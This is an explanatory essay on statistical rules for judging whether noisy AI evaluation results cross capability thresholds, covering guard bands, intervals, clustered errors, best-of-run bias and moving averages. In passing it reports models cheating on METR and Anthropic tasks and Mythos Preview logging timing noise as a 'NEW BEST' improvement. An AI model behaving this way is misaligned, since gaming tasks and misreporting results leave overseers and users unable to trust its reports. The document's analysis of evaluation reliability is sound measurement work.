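# Deciding that a capability threshold has been crossed when results are noisy: averaging windows and other rules

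## What does it mean to say that a noisy measurement has crossed a threshold?

A threshold is a level of some quantity that people set in advance, so that passing it changes what they do. Governments have set one for global warming at 1.5 °C, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have set several for what their own models can do. A threshold is easy to state but harder to apply when measurements are noisy, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing disagree. One result may be above the threshold and the next below it, and somebody still has to decide whether the quantity has crossed it.

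A capability threshold applies to an underlying value that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to judging items against limits, illustrates this with a steel gauge block. An inspector infers the block's length from a micrometer reading, allowing for heat and the micrometer's calibration. Whether the block meets its specification depends on its true length, but she must decide from the reading. With an AI model, the underlying value might be the share of tasks of some kind that the model would complete over an unlimited number of attempts, and the reading is its score on one test. If the score is above 50%, we can infer that the model has crossed a 50% threshold, but that inference can be wrong.

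A level threshold is a set value of a quantity, such as 1.5 °C of warming or a 50% success rate. A rate threshold is a set speed at which a quantity changes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set one at roughly double the earlier pace of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of checking a rate threshold into three steps: quantifying AI progress, establishing a baseline trend, and determining whether a new model breaks that trend. Each step introduces its own error, whereas checking a level threshold requires only one estimate.

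### What a complete rule fixes

OIML describes a test against a limit as measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. A rule for declaring a crossing has to specify something for each step: which quantity counts, how much evidence a declaration needs, and what happens after a declaration.

It is not always obvious what quantity a threshold applies to. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected from the model's help, and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Even when a company gives an exact number, it can be unclear how to measure the quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies'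 safety policies, credits Anthropic with a fairly precise figure for what would count as a "dramatic acceleration" in the scaling of AI models, but objects that the company did not indicate how it would measure this.

People most often fail to state what evidence is required. Metrologists call this the decision rule, which OIML defines as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits testing laboratories, complains in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) that many published standards contain no such rule and that some never mention uncertainty. A rule can be simple. In one of UKAS's examples, a vehicle passes a 2,200 kg limit if the scale shows less than 2,200 kg and the uncertainty of the weighing is no more than 100 kg.

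AI evaluations have the same gap. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) offers as a sample threshold an AI system that can write code which spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. This sets a success rate but not the number of attempts to run or the number of successes that count as a crossing. Until somebody fixes both numbers, two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose the testers make 20 attempts and treat two successes as a crossing. A model whose true rate is 5%, half the threshold, will succeed at least twice in about 26% of such tests, and a model exactly at 10% will fall short of two successes in about 39% of them. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds the threshold, and they want disagreements settled while the evaluation is being designed, before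 there are results.

On their account, the design should start with what follows from a declaration, because the decision at stake determines how strict everything else has to be. Anthropic's earlier safety policy included the consequence in its definition of a capability threshold. The threshold was a level set in advance, and a model reaching it signalled that the existing safeguards left more risk than before and that the company needed to upgrade them. A declaration that requires months of security work calls for a different standard of proof from one that adds a paragraph to a report. OIML accordingly treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, not a statistical one.

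### How large the noise is

Suppose somebody tests a line of AI models once a month. The underlying score starts at 40 in month 0 and rises by 1 point a month, so it reaches the threshold of 50 in month 10. Each monthly reading differs from the underlying score by a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely single readings scatter. With normal noise, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the underlying value and about 95% within two. In month 5, when the underlying score is 45, most readings fall between 37 and 53, and about one in nine reaches 50, five months before the underlying score does.

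The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. For the mean of n independent readings, it equals the standard deviation of a single reading divided by the square root of n. If the testers ran the test four times in one month and took the mean, the standard error would be 4/√4, or 2 points. They would need sixteen runs to halve it again.

When the noise is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A single reading of 53 gives an interval from about 45 to 61, and a mean of 53 over four runs gives one from about 49 to 57. If the measurement were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the underlying value. Metrologists usually speak of a coverage interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given what is known. The two intervals are the same here, provided that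 nobody has earlier information about the score.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. Often they are autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring readings tend to err in the same direction, because whatever pushed one reading too high still affects the next. If the correlation between one reading's error and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further step, the mean of four readings has a standard error of about 2.9 points instead of 2. That makes it slightly less precise than the mean of two independent readings. An analyst who ignores this will report an interval that is too narrow. Such intervals also don't account for a steady bias, such as a test that is too easy for every model by the same amount. OIML's procedures assume that known systematic errors have already been corrected.

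Noise affects estimates of rates more than estimates of levels. In this example, the true rise is 1 point a month, but an estimate from two readings six months apart has a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.8 points a month around that figure. The interval includes both no rise and a rise at twice the true rate.

### Three ways for a rule to fail

A rule can raise a false alarm by declaring a crossing that has not happened, miss a real crossing, or declare a real crossing late. The detection delay is the time between the crossing and the declaration.

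The simplest rule for the monthly scores is to declare a crossing at the first reading of 50 or more. It looks neutral, since a reading of exactly 50 is as likely to come from a model above the line as from one below it. UKAS makes the same point about limits in general: a decision taken on a reading right at the limit carries a 50% risk of being wrong. But the rule gets a fresh chance to go off every month. The chance that a reading stays below 50 is 99.4% in month 0, 98.8% in month 1, and so on down to 59.9% in month 9. The chance that all ten stay below is the product:

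0.994 × 0.988 × 0.977 × 0.960 × 0.933 × 0.894 × 0.841 × 0.773 × 0.691 × 0.599 ≈ 0.21

In the other 79% of cases, the rule triggers before the threshold is actually crossed. Half the time it has done so by month 7.

An obvious remedy is to require a reading that exceeds the threshold by some margin. Metrologists call this margin a guard band and typically set it to half the width of the 95% interval, about 8 points here. The table gives the results for two margins and for a rule that uses four test runs a month instead of one.

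| Declare a crossing at the first … | False alarm before month 10 | Average delay if there is no false alarm | No declaration by the end of month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading of 50 or more | 79% | 0.8 months | 1% |
| reading of 54 or more | 24% | 2.4 months | 34% |
| reading of 58 or more | 2% | 5.5 months | 85% |
| mean of four readings of 54 or more | 1% | 3.5 months | 76% |

A miss in the last column has to be defined by a date, such as a release decision at the end of month 12, because every one of these rules will eventually fire if the score keeps rising. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) build this kind of deadline into the theory in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*. They count the false alarms that occur before a fixed horizon, and they replace the average delay with one that the rule exceeds only with some small, chosen probability.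 With the bar at 58, the average delay is five and a half months, but a planner who wants less than a 5% chance of a longer delay has to allow nine months.

Down the first three rows, false alarms fall while delays and misses rise. No choice of bar can avoid this trade-off, because with the same readings a stricter bar can only postpone a declaration or cancel it. Postponing helps when the declaration would have been premature and hurts when it would have been correct, and nobody can tell which at the time. At the extremes, a rule that declares a crossing in month 0 has no delays or misses but always raises a false alarm, while a rule that never declares one raises no false alarms but misses every crossing. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, describe the choice as one between being trigger-happy and being too wary. In their field, where the standard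 problem is a sudden change at an unknown date, the usual approach is to cap the risk of a false alarm and then look for the rule with the shortest average delay under that cap.

Better measurement improves the results in every column. If the errors in the four runs are independent, the four-run rule in the last row beats the single reading of 58 in all of them, but it requires four times as much testing.

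Where to put the bar depends on which mistake is worse. A guard band above the threshold protects against false alarms. Someone mainly worried about missing a crossing would put the band below the threshold and declare a crossing at the first reading of 42, but would be too early in more than 99% of cases. For AI models, both mistakes are serious. Gekker and colleagues weigh the danger of releasing a model with undetected harmful abilities against the burden of needless restrictions. They add that overly strict evaluations can also erode trust, so that people discount the warning when a real risk appears.

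### Four verdicts from one interval

A single estimate with its 95% interval can stand in four positions relative to the line. For one monthly reading, with an interval of roughly 8 points either way and a threshold of 50, they are these:

- **Clearly below.** The whole interval lies under the threshold, which takes a reading below 42.
- **Crossing not excluded.** The reading is between 42 and 50. The best estimate is below the line but the interval extends over it.
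- **Best estimate above.** The reading is between 50 and 58. More likely than not the score has crossed, but the interval still includes values under the line.
- **Clearly above.** The whole interval lies over the threshold, which takes a reading above 58.

These describe the evidence, and the rule must specify which of them counts as a declaration that the threshold has been crossed. The strictest and the most cautious choices are 16 points apart. A rule may also allow an inconclusive result. In one UKAS example with a pressure limit of 120 kPa, a component passes at a reading of 120 or less and fails above 130, provided the measurement is precise enough, and everything else is retested. The second edition of Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide from a European network for analytical chemistry, added rules with conditional or inconclusive results.

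Near a threshold, a single reading usually gives one of the two middle verdicts. In month 10, when the true crossing happens, it does so 95% of the time. From month 3 to month 17, the two middle verdicts are together more likely than the two clear ones, so for those fifteen months a tester with one reading usually cannot tell for certain which side of the threshold the model is on.

Anthropic tested how much its models help people with protocols relevant to biological weapons, and the results came close to the threshold it had set in advance, a twofold improvement. Anterola and colleagues report improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for its successor, Opus 4.5, both from small samples and without confidence intervals. They also report that the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, and warn that the rise and the dip may both be noise. Without an interval,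 we can't strictly assign 1.97 to any of the four verdicts. But to count as clearly below 2, it would need a standard error under about 0.015, which a small trial is very unlikely to achieve, so the fair reading is that a crossing was not excluded.

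## Why do repeated evaluations of an AI model give different results?

Anthropic's biology trials gave a lower result for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, which could be due to chance, but the trials also gave participants different amounts of time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the protocols participants wrote scored an average of 0.50 with Opus 4 (two days), 0.61 with Opus 4.5 (four days) and 0.52 with Opus 4.6 (three days). Scores were higher when participants had more time, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the models.

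Some variation between evaluations is random, and testers can estimate its size and reduce it by collecting more data. The rest comes from choices about how to run and score the test, such as how many days it covers, and more data does not reduce it.

### The questions and the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's pass rate is the share it gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that the testers could have asked. The underlying value is the model's average score over that whole population. For n independent questions with right-or-wrong answers and a pass rate of p, the standard error is

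√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 questions and a pass rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

Two random processes contribute to this error. The testers may happen to pick hard or easy questions, and the model, which generates its answers partly at random, may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Miller separates the two. Let x be the model's long-run success rate on a question and σ² the variance of a single answer around that rate. The variance of the overall score is then

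( Var(x) + average σ² ) / n

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two-thirds of the variance therefore comes from randomness in the answers. Asking every question K times and averaging divides the second term by K. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. On true-or-false questions, doing so may turn a 60% success rate into 100% and a 40% rate into 0%. In his example, this triples the first term, from 1/12 to 1/4.

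One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6 shows why the distinction matters near a threshold. Anthropic used 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and set the threshold at solving more than half of them, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of 22.5. Suppose the difficulty of the tasks is spread as in Miller's example. If the 45 tasks represent all tasks of that kind, the 95% interval is about 17 to 25. If the threshold concerns only these 45, the first term drops out and the interval narrows to about 19.5 to 22.9. Both intervals extend above 22.5, so neither excludes a crossing.

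Neither interval accounts for the error that arises when a benchmark samples from the wrong population of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically graded tests favour clearly defined tasks, and so overstate what models can do in the messier work inside companies. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

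### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and many benchmarks break this assumption. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error:

√( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected 0.44. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H,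 the correction increased the error by only about a tenth.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same number of school mathematics problems comes from fewer templates, each of which produces many variants. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The ordinary 95% intervals did not widen, so with ten templates they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

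A standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect, gives the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten variants of each template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less. On SWE-bench Verified, taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

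Correcting afterwards works badly with few groups, because the data then contain little information about how groups differ. When Qiu took all 40 software tasks from one project, intervals built by resampling whole projects never contained the right value. He got much better results by estimating ρ from other questions or earlier test results and widening the intervals accordingly.

### Why small tests need different intervals

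The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent readings is close to normally distributed. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have few readings, because tasks are expensive to build and a run may take hours. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

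The problem is clearest at the extremes. If a model fails all ten attempts, p is 0, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten failures had proved that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval contains the underlying rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96 for 95%, its ends are

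( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 28%, so the model might still succeed more than a quarter of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities for the number of successes. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.

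### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version (checkpoint) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. The table gives 95% intervals for both success rates.

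| Checkpoint | Runs completed | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% |

These runs are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, even though its success rate was twice the older one's. If both had the same underlying rate, chance alone would have decided which nine of the 20 runs succeeded. Of the 167,960 ways to spread nine successes over 20 runs, 37% give one checkpoint at least six successes and the other at most three. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 37% is far above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

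AISI also tested both checkpoints on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that every other model failed in all 10 runs. If that includes the earlier checkpoint, a gap this large across the two networks combined would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An improvement therefore looks likely, based on the results from both networks together.

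Whether either result crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If the threshold is that a model can ever complete the attack, one genuine success is enough, and the earlier checkpoint crossed it in April. If the threshold is a success rate above 50%, neither result shows whether the model crossed it, because every interval in the table includes 50%. With ten runs, a model would need at least nine successes for its 95% interval to lie entirely above 50%.

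For an attacker who can keep trying, whether the model can ever succeed is closer to what matters. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Even at 11%, the lower end of the Wilson interval, the chance is about two-thirds. This chance depends on the number of attempts, which varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI's appendix lists some that score a single attempt and others that count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task would score 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16, even if neither evaluation contained an error.

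### Model, software, budget and grader

AISI's two results came from different versions of a model that were both called Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found that the shared name had confused the public debate. Some published comparisons used the early version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyberattack tests, while Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger one. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Its final assessment used the highest scores from any snapshot, so the combined scores may show more capability than any single version has.

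Results also depend on how much text testers let a model read and write on a task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still making more progress as it approached that limit. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million, because without the cap the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could handle. This cap makes models comparable over time but understates what each can do. If a threshold concerns what an attacker could achieve, the test needs a token limit based on what an attacker could afford.

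Models also work through a scaffold, the software that gives them tools, keeps track of their work and passes results back to them. A better scaffold can raise an unchanged model's score considerably, and a faulty one can lower it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of working text even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6 and reached the same conclusions.

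The last part of the set-up is the grader. When a program marks the answers, its errors affect every run in the same direction. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's web-search scores from 83.97% to 83.73%. Human judgement can shift much more. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Five said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic then questioned those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported 0 out of 16. Because Anthropic questioned only the people who had said yes, the follow-up could only lower the count, though it may well have corrected real misunderstandings.

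### How cheating changes the time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The intervals were much wider for stronger models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

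METR needs tasks long enough for a model to fail in order to find the length at which it starts failing, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. AISI has the same problem with its own version of the measure, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the tight token cap. Such results give a lower bound for the estimate but do little to limit how high it could be.

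The result also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The model would therefore cross a one-hour threshold if the required success rate were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of runs. The model had often cheated, meaning that it passed a task by a route the task did not allow. Counting these attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

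If the threshold were 50 hours, the first method would put the model clearly below it. The second method's best estimate would be above it, but with an interval too wide to rule out much. The third method's estimate would be more than five times the threshold. Repeating the runs would not resolve the disagreement, because the three methods measure different quantities.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is right if the question is what the model does when given such work, because a model that cheats has not done the task. But the model might have succeeded honestly had it tried, so this method can understate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it would have failed, but in this case doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success is harder to defend, since the score then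 reflects a weakness in the test more than the skill it was meant to measure. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. When Mythos Preview cheated on two of Anthropic's research tasks, Anthropic excluded the affected trials, so METR and Anthropic would treat the same behaviour differently.

### The best of many runs

The scores discussed so far have mostly been averages, but testers often report the best run. Anthropic ran each of its automated tests of AI research ability 30 times for Opus 4.6 and in most cases reported the maximum. A maximum tends to overestimate typical performance because it comes from the run with the luckiest error, and this bias grows with the number of runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten readings is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the underlying value, and the best of 30 is 2.0 above. In month 5 of the earlier monthly-testing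 example, about one reading in nine reached the threshold of 50, although the underlying score was 45. The best of 30 such readings would reach it 96% of the time.

The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which the model itself reported noise as an improvement. A user had asked it to make a program run faster. At the end it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed identical code again. It had noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a reading of 7.473 as "NEW BEST" even though the program had not become faster. Anthropic puts this reading about two standard deviations below the median. Among 100 timings of the same code, the chance of at least one that low is about 90%.

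Measuring the winning entry again, in runs separate from those that selected it, removes the bias. METR did this when it asked AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress, but their gains turned out to be noise when checked. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Stopping as soon as a result looks good creates the same bias as picking the best result afterwards.

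The best score is still the right measure of the most a model can achieve. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a heavy calculation on a chip. Each attempt produces a different program, and the user can keep the fastest, even if the model needed luck to find it. If that program is still fast when timed again, its result was not due to luck in the timing.

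Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40. The best results in its two system cards were these:

| Model and scaffold | Best speedup | Above 200 | Above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, standard | 252 | yes | no |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 190 | no | no |
| Opus 4.6, experimental | 427 | yes | yes |
| Mythos Preview, standard | 399 | yes | yes |

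Opus 4.6 falls short of both thresholds with the standard scaffold and passes both with the experimental one. Anthropic interpreted the gap as a sign that its tools were limiting the model. If a threshold concerns the most the model can do, the relevant figure is 427, which is only a lower limit because a better scaffold might raise it. The standard scaffold is the better guide for a threshold about ordinary use, where a typical run is more informative than the best one.

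Maximums are also a poor way to compare models. Opus 4.5's best run passed the 200 line and Opus 4.6's did not, although Anthropic says the newer model performed substantially better over many samples with the same scaffold. A maximum depends on one run, so it can fall even when nearly all the other runs improve. It can also rise because the testers made more attempts. Anyone setting a threshold for a best score therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the scaffold and the token budget.

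## What does averaging over a window gain, and what does it cost?

In the monthly-testing example, a tester who waits for a reading of 50 or more considers only one month's reading at a time. With a trailing window, she averages the latest w readings each month and declares a crossing when the average reaches 50. Taking averages is the simplest way to smooth data, according to *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Averaging reduces the noise, but while the score is rising, the average includes readings from months when the score was lower.

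### How long the window should be

Suppose the underlying value rises by b per period and each period's reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The mean of the last w readings has a standard deviation of σ/√w, but it estimates the value from (w − 1)/2 periods ago, the average age of the readings. This delay is called the lag, and it makes the mean b(w − 1)/2 lower than the current value on average.

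The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the current value, combines the two:

( b(w − 1)/2 )² + σ²/w

In the example, b is 1 point a month and σ is 4 points. The error is 6.33 with a window of three months, 6.25 with four and 7.2 with five, so four is best. In general, the best w is close to the solution of w²(w − 1) = 2σ²/b², which depends only on the ratio of the noise to the rise, and only weakly. If the noise doubled, or the score rose half as fast, the best window would be five months instead of four. If the score did not rise at all, there would be no lag, so a longer window would always be better.

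The table shows what happens when a tester declares a crossing at the first mean of 50 or more. It assumes she started early enough to fill the window.

| Window | Lag (months) | Standard deviation (points) | Mean squared error | False alarm before month 10 | Average delay if there is no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 79% | 0.8 months |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.25 | 12% | 2.1 months |
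| 6 months | 2.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 2% | 3.0 months |
| 12 months | 5.5 | 1.2 | 31.6 | under 0.1% | 6.0 months |

Averaging works better here than a guard band because it uses the earlier readings as well as the latest. The four-month mean has fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than waiting for a single reading of 54. The six-month mean matches the false-alarm rate of a bar at 58, with a delay of 3 months instead of 5.5.

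The best window for declaring a crossing may be longer than the one with the smallest error. Going from four months to six makes the estimate worse, but it cuts false alarms from 12% to 2% while adding less than a month of delay. Twelve months is hard to justify in this example, because the twelve-month mean is a worse estimate of the current score than a single reading.

The longer windows also have low false-alarm rates in large part because they lag. In month 9, when the underlying score is 49, the twelve-month mean is centred on 43.5, so it is very unlikely to reach 50. That protection disappears if the score stops rising. Suppose it settles at 48. Once the window contains only readings from the plateau, the chance of a mean of 50 or more in any given month is 31% for a single reading, 16% for four months, 11% for six and 4% for twelve. Anyone who keeps checking will eventually get a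 false alarm, even with the twelve-month window.

Anthropic has had trouble with lag in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for the company's planned public share sale. In the first version, from October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

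### When errors persist from month to month

Averaging helps less when errors are autocorrelated. For example, if the testers use a faulty scaffold from January to April, all four monthly scores will be too low, and so will their average.

The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise mean. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is ρ and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the effective size of a long series of n readings is about

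n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, twelve months carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. The standard deviation of the twelve-month mean is 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 if the months were independent, and the lag is still 5.5 months.

Four months is still the best window at this correlation, but it reduces the mean squared error only from 16 for a single reading to 10.5, compared with 6.25 when errors are independent. The chance of a false alarm in month 9, when the four-month mean is 50 or more, also rises from 11% to 19%. Testers will usually have to judge the correlation from what they know about the test, because a dozen readings are too few to estimate it well.

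### Other ways to combine the readings

A centred window averages readings from both sides of a date. For a steady rise, the higher readings after the date balance the lower ones before it, so the mean has no lag. But the tester has to wait for the later readings. A five-month window centred on month 10 uses the readings from months 8 to 12, the same ones as the trailing window of month 12. The documentation of the statistics program JMP describes plotting a mean of w readings either at the latest reading or, for odd w, (w − 1)/2 periods earlier. A centred window therefore gives a better date for the crossing, but nobody learns of the crossing any sooner. This suits a historical record, and climate scientists use centred twenty-year windows, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide now whether to upgrade its security.

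An exponentially weighted average gives the newest reading the weight λ and the previous average the weight 1 − λ, so each reading counts for less as it ages. StatTools, a collection of statistical guides, describes it as conceptually the same as averaging a number of consecutive observations. If the rise is steady and the noise is independent, setting λ = 2/(w + 1) gives the same lag, (w − 1)/2, and the same standard deviation, σ/√w, as a flat window of w months, so λ = 0.4 matches a four-month window. An unusual reading fades gradually from the weighted average, but it keeps its full weight in a flat window until it drops out, and the mean can then jump even if nothing happened that month.

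A median protects better than a mean against a single bad reading. If a grading bug adds 30 points to one month's score, the five-month mean rises by 6 points, while the median rises no further than the next-highest reading. But with normally distributed noise, the median of five readings has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the mean. Both lag a steady rise by the same amount. I would choose the median where occasional faulty runs are a bigger worry than ordinary scatter.

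The tester can also fit a straight line through the last w readings and take its value in the latest month. If the rise really is steady, this estimate has no lag, but its variance is much larger:

σ²(4w − 2) / ( w(w + 1) )

When the line is fitted to four months, its endpoint has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, hardly better than a single reading. A line fitted to nine months is about as accurate as the four-month mean, and a twelve-month line is better, with a mean squared error of 4.7. These comparisons hold only while the score keeps rising at the same pace. Suppose the score reaches 49 in month 9 and then stops rising. In month 13, the twelve-month line will on average end at 50.4, above a threshold that the score never reached. A trailing mean would not overshoot on average, because it doesn't extrapolate.

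Relying on a forecast carries the same risk over a longer period. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Such a declaration can come before the threshold is crossed, but it depends on the forecast being right.

### Several readings above the line

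A persistence rule counts exceedances instead of averaging scores. It may require two in a row, for example, or three out of the last five readings. Official definitions of El Niño and recession build on similar ideas. In the monthly example, the chance of two exceedances in a row before month 10 is 21%, compared with 79% for at least one exceedance. If there is no false alarm, the two-in-a-row rule has an average delay of 2.3 months. For three out of the last five, the figures are 9% and 2.6 months.

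An average usually does better than a persistence rule with the same data because it uses each reading's distance from the threshold, whereas a persistence rule treats 49.9 and 35 alike. The five-month mean gives a false alarm only 5% of the time, with an average delay of 2.5 months. But under a persistence rule, one wildly wrong score counts as at most one reading above the threshold, and an outsider can check the rule without knowing any statistics.

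Autocorrelation is especially damaging to a rule that requires consecutive readings to reach the threshold. The readings in months 8 and 9 both reach 50 about 12% of the time if they are independent, but about 20% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Requiring the two readings to come from separately built tests would help more than requiring them to come from consecutive months.

### What "sustained" has to specify

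People often say that a threshold counts as crossed only when the rise is sustained. To apply this rule, they need to know the length of the window, which statistic to calculate from it, and whether a later fall cancels the declaration.

Even without noise, the length of the window can determine whether a crossing is declared. In month 12 of the example, the underlying score is 52, but the noise-free mean would be 50.5 over four months, 49.5 over six and 46.5 over twelve. Someone who picks the window after seeing the data can therefore choose whether to declare a crossing, and defend either choice as reasonable smoothing.

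The choice of statistic matters just as much. Suppose the underlying score stays at 52, and the rule requires it to be "above 50 for six months". If the mean of six readings must be at least 50, the data will meet the requirement 89% of the time. This falls to 73% if at least four of the six readings must be at least 50, and to 11% if all six must be. The last version seems the most natural reading of the rule, but it gets harder to satisfy as the tester takes more readings.

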